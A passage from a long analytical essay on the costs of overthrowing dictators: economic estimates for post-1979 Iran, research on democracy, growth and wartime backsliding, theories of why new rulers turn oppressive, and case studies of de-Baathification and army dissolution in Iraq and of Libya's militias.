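Synthetic Iran, an invented country used for comparison, had almost the same income as the real Iran until the revolution. Iran's income then fell, while Synthetic Iran's held up. The average Iranian lost about $3,150 a year in 2010 dollars, or roughly $34,660 over the eleven years, which is 40 percent of what they could otherwise have earned. A similar comparison published by the Economic Research Forum (2023) suggests that life expectancy would have been about five years longer without the revolution and the war with Iraq.

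The estimate of lost income is probably somewhat too high around its peak. The revolution disrupted Iranian oil exports and helped drive up the world price, which enriched other exporters, and Saudi Arabia pumped more to fill the gap. Oil exporters make up over 40 percent of Synthetic Iran, so some of its prosperity around 1980 would not have existed without the revolution. This alone is unlikely to explain all of a loss this large, though, since Tunisia makes up more than half of Synthetic Iran.

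Dividing the loss between the revolution and the war is much harder, because Iraq invaded in September 1980, less than two years after the monarchy collapsed in February 1979. The smallest annual loss was $1,572 in 1978, a year of strikes and protests when the shah was still on the throne. The largest was $5,135 in 1981, the first full year of the war. The timing suggests that the war made things considerably worse, but factional struggles and the disruption of business continued alongside it. Farzanegan treats the revolution and the war as one event and doesn't try to estimate their separate effects.

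A study of whether a change of regime by itself ruins an economy should exclude the effects of the Iran-Iraq war. But someone deciding whether to start a revolution should also consider the wars it makes more likely, and Iraq might not have attacked Iran if the shah had still been in power.

Following Iran for longer doesn't solve this, because later events also affect the outcome. Spruk (2026) applied synthetic controls to the confrontation with the West that intensified in 2006 and 2007. He found large and persistent losses of income, foreign investment and trade, along with worse corruption and a weaker rule of law. If he is right, attributing the whole gap from 1979 to the present to the revolution overstates the harm it did, although the confrontation might never have happened under a different regime.

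### What a lasting democracy is worth

Iran exchanged one dictatorship for another. For countries that instead make a lasting change to democracy, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that income per head after 25 years is about 20 percent higher than it would have been under continued dictatorship. The study covered 175 countries between 1960 and 2010.

Simple comparisons can easily miss this gain, because countries tend to become democracies after a temporary fall in income. A researcher who starts from the bottom of the slump will mistake the recovery for a benefit of democracy. One who starts from before the slump may find no benefit at all. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with the problem in three ways:

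- They predicted each country's income from its own recent income and its permanent traits, then checked whether new democracies did better than predicted. The long-run gain was about 20 percent.
- They estimated from past income how likely each country was to democratize, and used this to make the two groups comparable. Incomes rose gradually until they were 20 to 25 percent higher.
- They used only the part of democratization that followed from regional waves, such as when neighbours with a similar political history had just changed regime. The preferred estimate was about 25 percent.

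The third method addresses hidden domestic causes, such as a talented generation of reformers who bring both elections and growth. It could still give a wrong result if a whole region enjoyed good fortune at the same time, although Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate political waves from regional economic shocks. Many earlier studies found that democracy had no effect on growth, or a negative one. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that some of these studies disagree with theirs because they mishandled the slump. The finding is fairly convincing because three methods with different weaknesses produced similar results.

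The evidence is less clear on how democracy raises income. New democracies seem to invest more, spend more on schools and health, reform their economies and have less unrest. The gain in income doesn't depend on how rich the country was initially, but it is larger where more people have attended secondary school.

A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is about 0.7 percent of extra growth a year. After five years that would add up to less than 4 percent, which one bad harvest or a fall in export prices could hide. A country also has to stay democratic to get the full gain, and Acemoglu and colleagues counted 71 changes away from democracy as well as 122 changes to it.

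Someone planning to remove a dictator can't count on the 20 percent gain, because democracy may not follow. If the odds of democracy are even, and a new dictatorship would do no better or worse than the old one, the expected gain after 25 years is 10 percent, before subtracting any losses from a war.

### Governments that win wars

Wars also change the institutions of the countries that fight them. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) started from 299 armed conflicts since 1948. They kept only countries that had fought in no other conflict from five years before the start to ten years after, to avoid mixing the effects of several wars. This left 135 conflicts, most of them civil wars. They measured democracy with an average of V-Dem's five main indices and compared the countries at war with countries in the same region that were at peace throughout.

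Democracy fell by about 3 percent relative to the peaceful countries when the conflict began. The gap grew for eight years and was 13 percent after ten. Half of the conflicts ended within three years, which means that much of the damage came after the fighting was over.

The average country's score rose by 16 percent in a decade, so a country with a relative decline of 13 percent would have ended the decade about where it started. For many countries, war may have halted progress for a decade rather than moved them toward dictatorship.

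The countries that went to war had been liberalising slightly faster than the others, so they were probably not already in decline. But fast liberalisation might itself be fragile, so Benmelech and Monteiro excluded the countries whose scores had changed most steeply before the war. They still found the later decline.

Governments weakened democracy by censoring the media more, purging more judges and restricting the right to form parties and associations. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a leader would take office by irregular means, such as a coup, rose by 10 percentage points from a normal level of about 4 percent. The chance that the constitution would be suspended rose by 16 points from about 5 percent. Leaders also came to depend more on the army for support.

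Ten years after the start of a conflict, democracy was nearly 40 percent lower in the winning countries than in peaceful ones, but it had not declined in the losing countries. Benmelech and Monteiro think that victory makes a leader more popular, lets him portray his opponents as unpatriotic and gives him an excuse to take extraordinary powers. Defeat often brings in new leaders, who have less chance to build on wartime powers.

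Only 35 percent of the conflicts had a clear victor, so the result depends on fewer than fifty of them. In a civil war, a country counts as a winner when its government wins, so a country whose rebels overthrow a dictator presumably counts as a loser. The finding is therefore a warning about governments that defeat a challenger, but weak evidence about rebels who take over. The absence of decline among losers isn't very reassuring either, because a country that was already a dictatorship had little democracy to begin with.

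Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that countries which became more autocratic during a war were more likely to win it. Countries with large political changes in either direction were less likely to win. This weakens another explanation for why victory and decline go together, that a leader who is ready to purge judges may also be readier to fight a rebellion to the end. It also weakens the usual defence of emergency rule, that the war could not have been won without it.

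Wars between states caused no institutional decline on average, so a democracy's own institutions are at less risk when it overthrows a foreign dictator than when it defeats an armed movement at home. Declines were concentrated in countries that were democracies before the conflict, had small governments relative to their economies, and were fighting for the first time. Among civil wars, declines occurred only in ethnically divided societies. A young democracy that has just beaten an armed attempt to seize power fits much of this description. Its courts and newspapers may become much weaker within five years, even if they seem healthy at the time of victory.

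### Five years, twenty-five or fifty

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the date of measurement matters even when everything ends well. Suppose that a violent transition costs a country 10 percent of its income for ten years. Income then improves steadily until, in year 25, it is 20 percent higher than it would have been under the old ruler, and it stays there. In a harsher version the early loss is 40 percent, as in Iran, but the country still becomes a lasting democracy. The totals in the table are in years of normal income:

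| Years after the removal | Mild loss: income that year | Mild loss: total so far | Severe loss: income that year | Severe loss: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10% | −0.5 | −40% | −2.0 |
| 15 | 0 | −1.25 | −20% | −5.5 |
| 25 | +20% | −0.25 | +20% | −5.5 |
| 50 | +20% | +4.75 | +20% | −0.5 |

After 25 years the two countries look equally successful, but people in the one with the severe transition have lost five and a half years of income. The country with the mild transition makes up its lost income in year 26, and the other does so in year 52. Background growth would bring these dates forward, because later gains would be larger in money, while giving less weight to the distant future would push them back. If the transition led to another dictatorship with the same economy as the old one, neither country would ever make up its loss.

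These calculations also leave out the people who died, and they count one generation's gains as offsetting another's losses. The French abolished the guilds in the Rhineland in 1795, but the benefit did not show up in the size of the towns until about 1875, when almost everyone who had been an adult in 1795 was dead.

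## Theories of why one oppressive ruler is followed by another

A change of regime can fail because the old rulers come back, as they did in Hanover after Napoleon's defeat, or because the winners start to govern like the people they overthrew. Most fallen dictatorships have given way to new ones, and many of the new rulers had promised freedom. Some were lying, but dishonesty can't easily explain a result this common. Political scientists and economists have proposed causes that would affect sincere revolutionaries too. Four of their theories concern how large organisations work, the wealth and weapons that old elites keep, the small number of supporters a dictator needs, and the inability of allies to make binding promises.

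### The organisation that wins

Defeating an entrenched ruler usually takes an organisation. Michels (1970), in *Oligarchy*, a reprinted extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, argued that every large organisation ends up controlled by a few people. He knew the German Social Democrats from the inside, and thought that even a party devoted to equality could not avoid this.

An organisation with ten thousand members can't debate every decision in one hall, so the members choose delegates, whom they watch closely at first. Early leagues of Italian farm workers elected a chief only if he won four-fifths of the votes, and he needed every member's signature before he could negotiate with employers. Some English unions picked delegates by lot. As the organisation grows, it needs people who understand law, accounts and public speaking, so it hires professionals. They come to depend on their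 jobs for a living and to know the business far better than the members who are supposed to supervise them, and by then the members can rarely remove them.

Michels saw this in the school that the German party founded in Berlin in 1906 to train its officials. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. The leaders were also good at absorbing possible rivals. When young socialists started their own movement, the party and the unions set up a twelve-member committee to guide it and gave the young socialists four of the seats.

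Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy". If he was right, a few people will run any victorious movement, whatever its beliefs, and ordinary members will have the least control where winning required the most discipline. He compared democratic movements to waves that break on the same shoal. Challengers denounce the rulers, defeat them, merge with the old ruling class, and then face new challengers.

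A large, long-established organisation whose members regularly vote out their leaders would count against Michels's iron law of oligarchy. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one such organisation, the American printers' union, in which two parties competed for office and repeatedly replaced each other. This exception refutes a strict law, but oligarchy could still be a tendency. Even Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties.

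A bigger gap in the theory is that a country whose parties are all run by cliques is not necessarily a dictatorship. It can be quite free if the cliques can remove each other from office. Michels himself noted that a state has to leave some freedom of movement because its parties constantly clash. So his argument is most worrying where only one organisation remains after the victory.

### Old elites under new rules

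Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, ask why the same people often go on benefiting from a country's economy after it adopts a new constitution. They distinguish formal power, which comes from political rules such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. An elite that loses formal power can build up its informal power to compensate.

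In their model a small elite and a large body of citizens compete every year. Leaving out some detail, their strengths are:

elite's power = φ × the elite's total spending on influence

citizens' power = luck + η (η counts only in a democracy)

φ is how much power a unit of spending buys, and η is the advantage that democratic rules give to citizens. Luck means how well the citizens organise that year. Citizens could spend money too, but nobody contributes because each of them would gain so little from winning. The stronger side chooses the economic rules, such as whether landowners may hold down wages, and decides whether the country will be a democracy the following year.

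Suppose there are 30 landowning families, each unit of spending buys one unit of power (φ = 1), and a new democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 60. If each family spends 2 units more than before, the elite has the same chance of winning as under the dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the families will choose to spend this much if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. If it buys less, perhaps because the police now stop landowners' men from threatening voters, the elite makes up only part of the loss.

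In the version with full offset, a small increase in η, the strength of democracy, can make democracy less likely. The elite then has more to lose from democracy, so it spends more to prevent it and wins more often. Once η is so large that resistance is no longer worthwhile, the elite stops spending and democracy becomes permanent. In another version, the constitution is harder to change than economic policy. Democracy can then last for a long time while the elite usually gets the economic rules it wants, which Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

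The main example is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but the landowners kept their economic position and used violence and intimidation, restricted workers' movement, and took away the vote. Labour stayed cheap, and the region stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. By contrast, England's revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and led to the abolition of old privileges and trading monopolies, so the former elite had less to gain from fighting back and fewer resources to do it.

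The model predicts that where the old elite keeps its land, money and armed men, economic policy will change little and the elite will spend more than before on lobbying, bribes or militias. The spending prediction is the more useful test, because if policy stayed the same without that extra spending, the cause would have to be something else, such as habit. A lasting rise in farm wages after reformers changed only the voting rules would also count against the model.

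Elites may recover part of what they lose when a country becomes democratic, but on average they don't recover everything. In 2008 Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that their model might explain why democracies had grown no faster than dictatorships since the Second World War. They later found, with two colleagues, that lasting democracies do become richer, which counts against this suggestion.

The model also assumes that the elite stays the same, so it fits a country where landowners outlast a dictator, but not one where revolutionaries drive out the landowners and then behave like them. Acemoglu and Robinson admit this. They mention Bolivia, Mexico and parts of Africa after independence, where new elites adopted policies "in line with the worst practices of their predecessors", and suggest that Michels's ideas may apply there. In *The Empire Problem*, Naficy (2026) thinks that new rulers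 find the old state machinery useful, as the Bolsheviks did with the tsars' centralised state. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the people around a new ruler let him use it.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

According to selectorate theory, a ruler's supporters keep him in power because he pays them. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) assume that a leader wants first to stay in power and then to control as much money as possible. He needs the support of a "winning coalition", drawn from a larger pool called the "selectorate". In a military junta the coalition may be a few dozen officers, while in a democracy it includes a large share of the voters.

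Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on keeping its supporters loyal. If the ruler needs 1,000 of them, he can give each $1 million. If he needs five million, he can give each only $200, and he would do better to spend the money on hospitals or honest courts that they can all use. A ruler who needs few supporters therefore pays them privately and neglects everyone else, even if he is no greedier than a democratic prime minister.

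The size of the pool also matters. If a million people could fill those 1,000 places, a supporter who backs a challenger will probably not get a place in the next coalition. The challenger can promise him one but, after winning, may prefer people he trusts more. Most supporters therefore stay loyal as long as they expect the ruler to survive.

A leader who takes power in a revolution has the same incentives. He too would prefer to depend on a few people whom he can easily replace. His supporters may agree to a smaller coalition if they expect to remain in it, because each of them will get more. They are worst off in a medium-sized coalition, where private rewards are already small but the government still provides little for the public. They might therefore accept either a larger or a smaller coalition, which would help to explain why half-open regimes are so unstable.

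Selectorate theory predicts that rulers' conduct depends much more on how many supporters they need to stay in power than on their character or ideals. King Leopold II governed Belgium with an elected parliament, but in the Congo, which he owned personally, his agents forced people to collect rubber and killed many of those who resisted. The ruler was the same in both places, though racism and distance from the victims must also have made a difference. The theory would be hard to defend if many rulers who needed equally few supporters treated the public very differently for decades.

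Nobody can count the coalition of people a dictator needs, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate its size from V-Dem's expert ratings of how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether a family, army or single party controls the succession. These ratings are good measures of open political competition. But most theories of democracy predict that competition improves government, so a link between the ratings and better government is weak evidence for the coalition theory in particular.

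### Overthrows that never happen

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect the risk of overthrow to change institutions more than overthrow itself does, because rulers can usually see some dangers coming. They argue that a leader who fears a mass uprising will widen the coalition and liberalise, to give the public less reason to revolt, while one who fears a coup will purge disloyal supporters and rely on fewer people. If the response works, the country's institutions change without an overthrow, so the change doesn't appear in a list of revolutions.

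They tested this in about 160 countries. They first estimated each leader's yearly risks of facing a revolution or a coup and of losing office. They based these estimates on the existing institutions, the economy, recent protests, the leader's time in office, and whether the leader would die of a chronic illness within five years. They then compared these risks, and the actual events, with the change in coalition size over the following two years.

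Actual revolutions had no average effect on the size of the coalition, because about as many widened it as narrowed it. But on a scale from 0 to 1, coalitions grew by about 0.014 for every ten percentage points of extra estimated risk of revolution, and shrank by about 0.037 for every ten points of extra estimated risk of a coup. Actual coups seemed to shrink coalitions by about 0.05 in the simpler analysis, but they didn't clearly shrink or grow them on average once Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the effect vary with the existing institutions.

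The argument is weaker for how much institutions change than for the direction in which they change. In the simpler analysis, an actual change of leader raised the variance of institutional change (how unpredictable it is) by about 83 percent. The risk of losing office would have to rise by about 24 percentage points to have as large an effect. In the smallest coalitions, actual changes of leader had large effects and tended to bring liberalisation, which fits Jones and Olken's finding about assassinated autocrats.

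Apart from permanent differences between countries, the statistical models explained less than 10 percent of the variation in actual coups, revolutions and changes of leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, since a competent ruler will act to prevent any coup that is easy to predict. They may be right, but then bad forecasts can't count against the theory. Better evidence against it would be a large group of rulers who faced a high risk of revolt, changed nothing and survived anyway. Instead, a high risk of losing office was associated with large institutional changes among leaders who survived, but not among those who fell. The leaders who fell may have done so because they didn't adapt, or some may have fallen before they had time to try.

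In their survey of research on dictatorships, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) also stress threats that are never carried out. They cite James Fearon's argument that only the threat of protest makes governments keep holding regular elections.

If this work is right, the effects of removing a ruler can't be judged against his past rule alone, because pressure may improve or worsen his rule while he stays in power. The kind of pressure also matters. Foreign governments that encourage officers to plot against a dictator might provoke a purge and leave power in fewer hands, even if no coup takes place, while a credible threat of mass protest might lead the regime to open up.

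### When the common enemy is gone

Rival groups often fight a dictator together even though they expect trouble from each other later. In *Who Joins and Who Fights*, Steinwand and Metternich (2020) argue that armed groups weigh the benefits of combining their strength against worries about how they will divide the spoils, and they find considerable support for this in data on civil wars. While the dictator is still dangerous, a group that turns on its ally risks losing the war, so fear of him keeps the allies together even if they don't trust each other much. Victory removes that fear and gives them a treasury, an army and a police force to quarrel over.

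The alliance may even fight better because its members distrust each other. In Niou and Zeigler's model, from *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, rivalry makes allies commit more resources and leave less of the work to others, so they are more likely to win. The weaker ally commits a larger share of its resources. If real coalitions work this way, the group with the most to fear from its partner may also be the more exhausted one when they win.

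Even then the winners should be able to strike a deal, because fighting destroys things that they could have shared. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fail to do so even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose that two factions have just won together. They can share 100 units of revenue now and 400 later. A fight at either time would destroy 50 and give the winner everything that remained. One faction is growing stronger, perhaps because it controls army recruitment, and the other is getting weaker. The weakening faction would win half the time now but only one time in ten later. Its choices are:

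Fight now: 0.5 × (500 − 50) = 225

Wait: at most 100 + 0.1 × (400 − 50) = 135

The second figure assumes that the growing faction hands over all of today's revenue, which is the most it can offer. Later it can set the terms, and it will give the weakening faction only 35, the amount that faction could then expect from fighting. Even the largest offer today is therefore too small, so the weakening faction attacks, although the two sides together lose 50 by fighting.

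Powell allows for a slightly larger promise. The growing faction could expect 0.9 × 350 = 315 from a later fight, so it might keep any deal that left it at least that much. It could then credibly promise 85 of the later 400 instead of 35, but waiting would still be worth only 185.

A binding promise of at least 125 of the later revenue would keep the peace. The growing faction would be glad to make it, since it would then have 275 instead of the 225 it can expect from fighting now:

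| | Weakening faction | Growing faction |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 225 | 225 |
| Wait, and the growing faction sets the later terms | at most 135 | at least 365 |
| Wait, with the largest promise it has reason to keep | at most 185 | at least 315 |
| Binding promise of 125 later | 225 | 275 |

But nobody can hold the growing faction to the promise once it is the stronger side. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace would save. In this example, the growing faction's expected gain from fighting rises from 225 to 315, a shift of 90, while peace saves only 50.

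By Powell's more generous calculation, the two factions could reach an agreement without an outside enforcer if the weakening faction would still win about 22 percent of later fights instead of 10 percent, or if a fight would destroy about 80 units instead of 50. Letting the weakening faction keep some of its troops might therefore do more for peace than a declaration of unity.

Like a fast-growing army, an advantage to striking first can cause such shifts. This advantage might exist if both leaders live in the same capital and either could arrest the other overnight. If fighting would destroy a tenth of everything at stake and both sides care enough about the future, no division is safe when attacking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. The bargain itself can also shift power. Powell shows that factions can survive a series of small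 concessions that change the balance gradually, but a concession that changes it abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war. Giving up command of the secret police seems more likely to change the balance abruptly than giving up a share of the budget.

The theory predicts that victorious allies will fight, or one will crush the other, when their relative strength is changing quickly and nobody can enforce a deal. The theory would be wrong if allies in that position regularly kept their agreements, or if most fighting broke out between allies whose relative strength was steady. It is hard to test because allies act on how strong they expect to be, and researchers can rarely observe those expectations.

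The main competing explanation is that each side misjudges the other's strength. That may explain why some wars start, but it explains long wars less well, because fighters should learn from experience. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Misjudgement is also less likely between former allies, who have watched each other fight.

Having more than two factions can make peace easier. Egorov and Sonin point out that many dictatorships depend on a balance among groups that can't defeat each other. If three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could destroy the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger rival. If it foresees this, it will refuse to join the attack, and all three will survive. The same reasoning suggests that destroying one faction can endanger another that had no part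 in the quarrel.

### The transitions that held

These theories are much better at explaining why one oppressive ruler follows another than why this sometimes doesn't happen. In the two decades after the Cold War, most dominant-party regimes that broke down gave way to democracy, even though the new leaders faced the pressures these theories describe, such as running organisations, paying supporters, and dealing with rich opponents and allies they couldn't fully trust.

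Each theory allows for success under some conditions, but none explains how a country comes to meet them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy lasts if the reforms are large enough. But an elite that can undo small reforms has reason to block large ones, and the model doesn't show how reformers overcome that opposition. For some parameter values, whether democracy becomes permanent depends only on what people expect, so two otherwise identical countries could end up with different regimes.

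Selectorate theory has a similar difficulty. Large coalitions tend to be stable once they exist, but a new leader would prefer a small one. Fear of the public might persuade him to accept a large one, but a revolutionary leader who has just won is often at his most popular and has the least to fear. Powell's reasoning shows that a binding promise would leave both factions better off than fighting, but not why only some factions managed to make one. Michels thought that rivalry between parties and a better-educated public could limit the power of leaders, but he did not explain why one victorious party tolerates its rivals while another bans them.

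The three formal theories also assume that leaders want power or wealth and will keep as much as they can. But some victorious leaders gave up power they could probably have kept. Nelson Mandela left office in 1999 after a single term, although South Africa's constitution allowed him a second.

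## Case comparisons: dismissing or keeping the old officials and army

Comparing a few cases in detail can show things that statistics miss. For example, if a data set records that a foreign army overthrew a government and that a civil war began within ten years, a historian can find out whether the people who fought in it had lost their jobs after the overthrow, who dismissed them, and what the victors expected them to do next.

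A single case can disprove a general rule. If one country abolishes its army and stays at peace, abolishing an army is not enough to cause a war. But a handful of cases can't show how much each cause contributed, because the countries differ in more ways than there are countries to compare. Writers also tend to choose cases with famous endings, and knowing the ending makes it easy to see every earlier decision as a step toward it.

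Iraq, Libya, Germany, Japan and Nicaragua all faced the same dilemma after a dictatorship lost power, because the old regime's officials ran the power stations and schools as well as the prisons. *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2010) cites Max Weber's observation that a conqueror can keep a bureaucracy working by replacing only the people at the top. A new government that dismisses many more than that may be left without a working state, but if it keeps too many, the old leadership may still control the army and the courts.

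### Iraq's two orders

American troops took Baghdad in April 2003. Paul Bremer, who governed Iraq until June 2004 as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, arrived on 12 May and issued his two most disputed orders within two weeks.

The first, on 16 May, barred the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from government jobs. It also covered the top three layers of management in every ministry, where more junior party members lost their posts too. Officials had considered several narrower versions:

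| Who would lose their jobs | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Top two ranks of the party | about 6,000 |
| Top three ranks | up to 5,000 |
| Top four ranks, as Bremer expected | about 20,000 |
| Top four ranks, by later estimates | 30,000 or more |

The two figures conflict, since the second can't be smaller than the first, which shows how little anyone knew about the party's membership. The first comes from *Lessons of the Iraqi De-Ba'athification Program for Iraq's Future* (Terrill, 2012), and the second from Egypt Independent's report on the findings of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. According to the same news report, adding the fourth rank exposed another 30,000 people to dismissal, including schoolteachers. The inquiry concluded that stopping at the third rank could have done far less damage.

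Estimates of the total number dismissed vary widely. James Dobbins and colleagues at RAND put it at about 30,000 in their history of the occupation, Terrill at 30,000 to 50,000, and Pfiffner at 85,000 to 100,000. *De-Baathification Statistics* (Cole 2005) reports an official's figures for the two most affected ministries, 18,000 people in education and 13,000 in industry. The authorities later exempted 11,000 of the education staff. These figures are hard to reconcile with a total of 100,000 unless local committees dismissed many people whom nobody in Baghdad counted.

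Party rank was a poor guide to what a person had done or believed. According to Terrill, a primary school teacher earned about $4 a month outside the party and about $200 as a member. The governor in Ramadi, a Sunni city west of Baghdad, told a British diplomat that half the members had joined because their jobs required it and only about a tenth out of conviction. The purge still removed a third of the health ministry's staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials.

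Bremer had meant people with clean records to get their jobs back on appeal. But he handed the process to the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians he had appointed, and the council put Ahmad Chalabi in charge. Chalabi was a returned exile who had publicly called for a wider purge than Germany's after the Second World War. He showed little interest in reinstating anyone, and Bremer had to override the council to get several thousand teachers rehired. The Iraq Inquiry heard that the American commander in Kirkuk province gave teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority. Chalabi's commission outlived the occupation, and in 2010 its successor disqualified leading Sunni candidates from the parliamentary election. Terrill concludes that a commission run by politicians to find internal enemies can become part of the country's power structure and be very hard to abolish.

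Dobbins and colleagues defend part of the policy. Most Shia and Kurds welcomed the purge, and an elected Iraqi government would probably have dismissed more people to make room for its own supporters. So the realistic alternative may have been a slower purge under Iraqi control rather than a milder one.

The second order, on 23 May, abolished the defence ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence services. About 385,000 members of the armed forces lost their positions, along with 50,000 people in presidential security units. Pfiffner also counts 285,000 interior ministry staff, but the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) does not list that ministry, and the Iraq Inquiry confirms that it and the police continued to exist.

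Bremer promised the soldiers a termination payment but gave no amount or date. Senior party members would get neither that payment nor a pension, and every officer from colonel upward counted as a senior member until he proved otherwise. A month later the occupation authorities announced a monthly stipend for career soldiers, and they began making payments a month after that. One senior officer said he had queued for two weeks without reaching the front.

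### Whether there was still an army to dissolve

Bremer's defence is that the army had already gone. He told Lopez of *National Review* that not a single unit was intact when the regime fell. Hundreds of thousands of Shia conscripts had gone home, he said, and would not have come back to an army they hated. Walter Slocombe, who drafted the order, made a similar case in an interview quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform*. He said that looters had wrecked the barracks and that the army had 11,000 generals, compared with 300 in the American army.

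These facts are largely right but incomplete. Before the invasion, American aircraft had dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers not to fight and promising that they could serve in the army afterwards. Many of those who went home had done what the Americans asked and expected the Americans to contact them. By mid-May, 137,000 had registered to return, according to Pfiffner. On 14 May Bremer ordered American officers to stop negotiating with the Iraqi military. The soldiers were already at home when the order to dissolve the army came nine days later, but they learned from it that they would not be called back as a group.

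Dobbins and colleagues accept that the army had fallen apart, but they think Bremer should have put all the soldiers on inactive status, kept paying them and recalled people selectively. This would have been cheap. Pfiffner describes a $20 payment as a large part of an enlisted man's yearly income, and giving $20 to all 385,000 soldiers would have cost less than $8 million, compared with the more than $5 billion the occupation eventually committed to electricity alone.

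Keeping the old army might not have produced a good one, though. Bremer kept the police, who remained a serious source of insecurity, while the new army became fairly competent after several years. Large-scale police training did not begin until late 2003, after the insurgency had taken root. Dobbins and colleagues therefore blame the slow reform of both forces more than the decision to keep one and abolish the other.

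### From dismissal to insurgency

Pfiffner argues that the two orders fed the insurgency by leaving families without an income, disrupting public services, weakening security, and angering men who had weapons and knew how to use them. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad had warned Bremer that the purge would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall. When the British diplomat David Richmond visited Ramadi in November 2003, his meetings were mostly about the dissolution of the army, and he reported that unemployment had pushed many people into illegal acts, including attacks on foreign troops. Local leaders who wanted jobs restored had a reason to stress the harm from unemployment, but his report fits what others had predicted in May.

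The rise of Islamic State a decade later seemed to confirm the link. *Islamic State, the offspring of Saddam* (Hassan and Weiss, 2015) finds that most of the group's top decision-makers had served in Saddam's military or security services. The commentator Seth Frantzman objected that Saddam's army had been so large that it was no surprise to find about 140 such men in the group's middle and senior ranks. *A Response to Criticism* (Orton, 2015) replies that Frantzman underestimates their impact.

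Frantzman has a point about the raw count, because Iraq had conscripted men for decades and almost any group of middle-aged Iraqi men would include former soldiers. But by his own figures, three of Islamic State's six most senior leaders had been officers under Saddam, which conscription doesn't explain. *Heirs of Zarqawi or Saddam*, a study of the leaders' careers over ten years, likewise finds that Islamic State had deeper roots in Iraqi networks, including the Baath Party, than some of its jihadist rivals did.

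The most direct challenge comes from an undergraduate thesis, *A Ba'athist Insurgency* (Fanlo 2016), which compared the backgrounds of Saddam's elite with those of insurgent leaders. The insurgent leaders were more likely to be foreign or to come from western Iraq, and less likely to have tribal origins. This counts against the view that Saddam's inner circle led the insurgency. It is much weaker evidence about dismissed sergeants and teachers, who would not appear in either group.

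Later decisions also did harm. *The Role of Iraq's Former Regime Elements in Islamic State*, a paper from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, largely blames Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, for the cooperation between former officials and jihadists, because he persecuted the officials and marginalised Sunnis in general. The Middle East Institute describes a vicious circle in which exclusion drew Sunnis into the insurgency, and their violence made Shia politicians less willing to relax the purge. The orders of 2003 very probably gave the insurgency recruits and a grievance, but the Islamic State of 2014 came after eleven years of exclusion.

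### Libya, where nobody gave the order

Libya ended up without an army even though no occupier dissolved it. Muammar Gaddafi feared coups, so he had kept the regular army weak and relied on special brigades commanded by relatives and loyalists. In 2011 part of the army defected, and the rest broke up under rebel attacks and NATO bombing. The rebels fought in hundreds of local brigades from towns such as Misrata and Zintan. They received some weapons from abroad and took others from the regime's abandoned depots, which NATO had no ground troops in the country to guard. The brigades obeyed their own commanders, and the National Transitional Council, the rebels' political leadership, never controlled them.

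Terrill found Libya's new leaders openly concerned to avoid the mistakes made in Iraq. Instead of leaving armed men without pay, the government hired them as auxiliary police and soldiers. But whole brigades joined under their existing commanders, so the state was paying for forces it could not command. The salaries also attracted many men who had not fought in the war. A commander who gave up his weapons would have lost his payroll, his influence in the capital and his protection against brigades that kept theirs. Each brigade might have preferred a national army to a country full of militias, but because of this commitment problem none could safely disarm first.

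Libya's purge came later, in May 2013, when parliament passed a Political Isolation Law under duress while armed groups surrounded ministries in Tripoli. The law barred from public office people who had held any of a wide range of posts at any time since Gaddafi's coup in 1969. It covered even the head of the parliament, Mohamed Magariaf, who had resigned as an ambassador in 1980 and spent three decades in opposition. By the second half of 2014, Libya had two rival governments, each dependent on militias. Several foreign governments had offered to train a new national force, but the training had barely begun when the country split.

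Jackson (2026), in *An Unlearned Lesson*, counts Libya and Iraq among five Middle Eastern regime-change operations that failed in the long run. He thinks leaders repeatedly mistook military strength for the ability to bring about political change. Comparing Libya with Iraq makes it harder to blame Iraq's violence on the second order alone, since Libya filled with armed groups without any such order. In both countries, thousands of men had weapons and no government had a force strong enough to collect them.

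### Germany and Japan after 1945

Supporters of a deep purge in Iraq took Germany as their model. According to Dobbins and colleagues, the purge of Nazis affected 2.5 percent of the population, about 25 times the share Bremer intended to reach in Iraq. Senior Nazis could do only manual labour, while senior Baathists lost only the right to hold government jobs.

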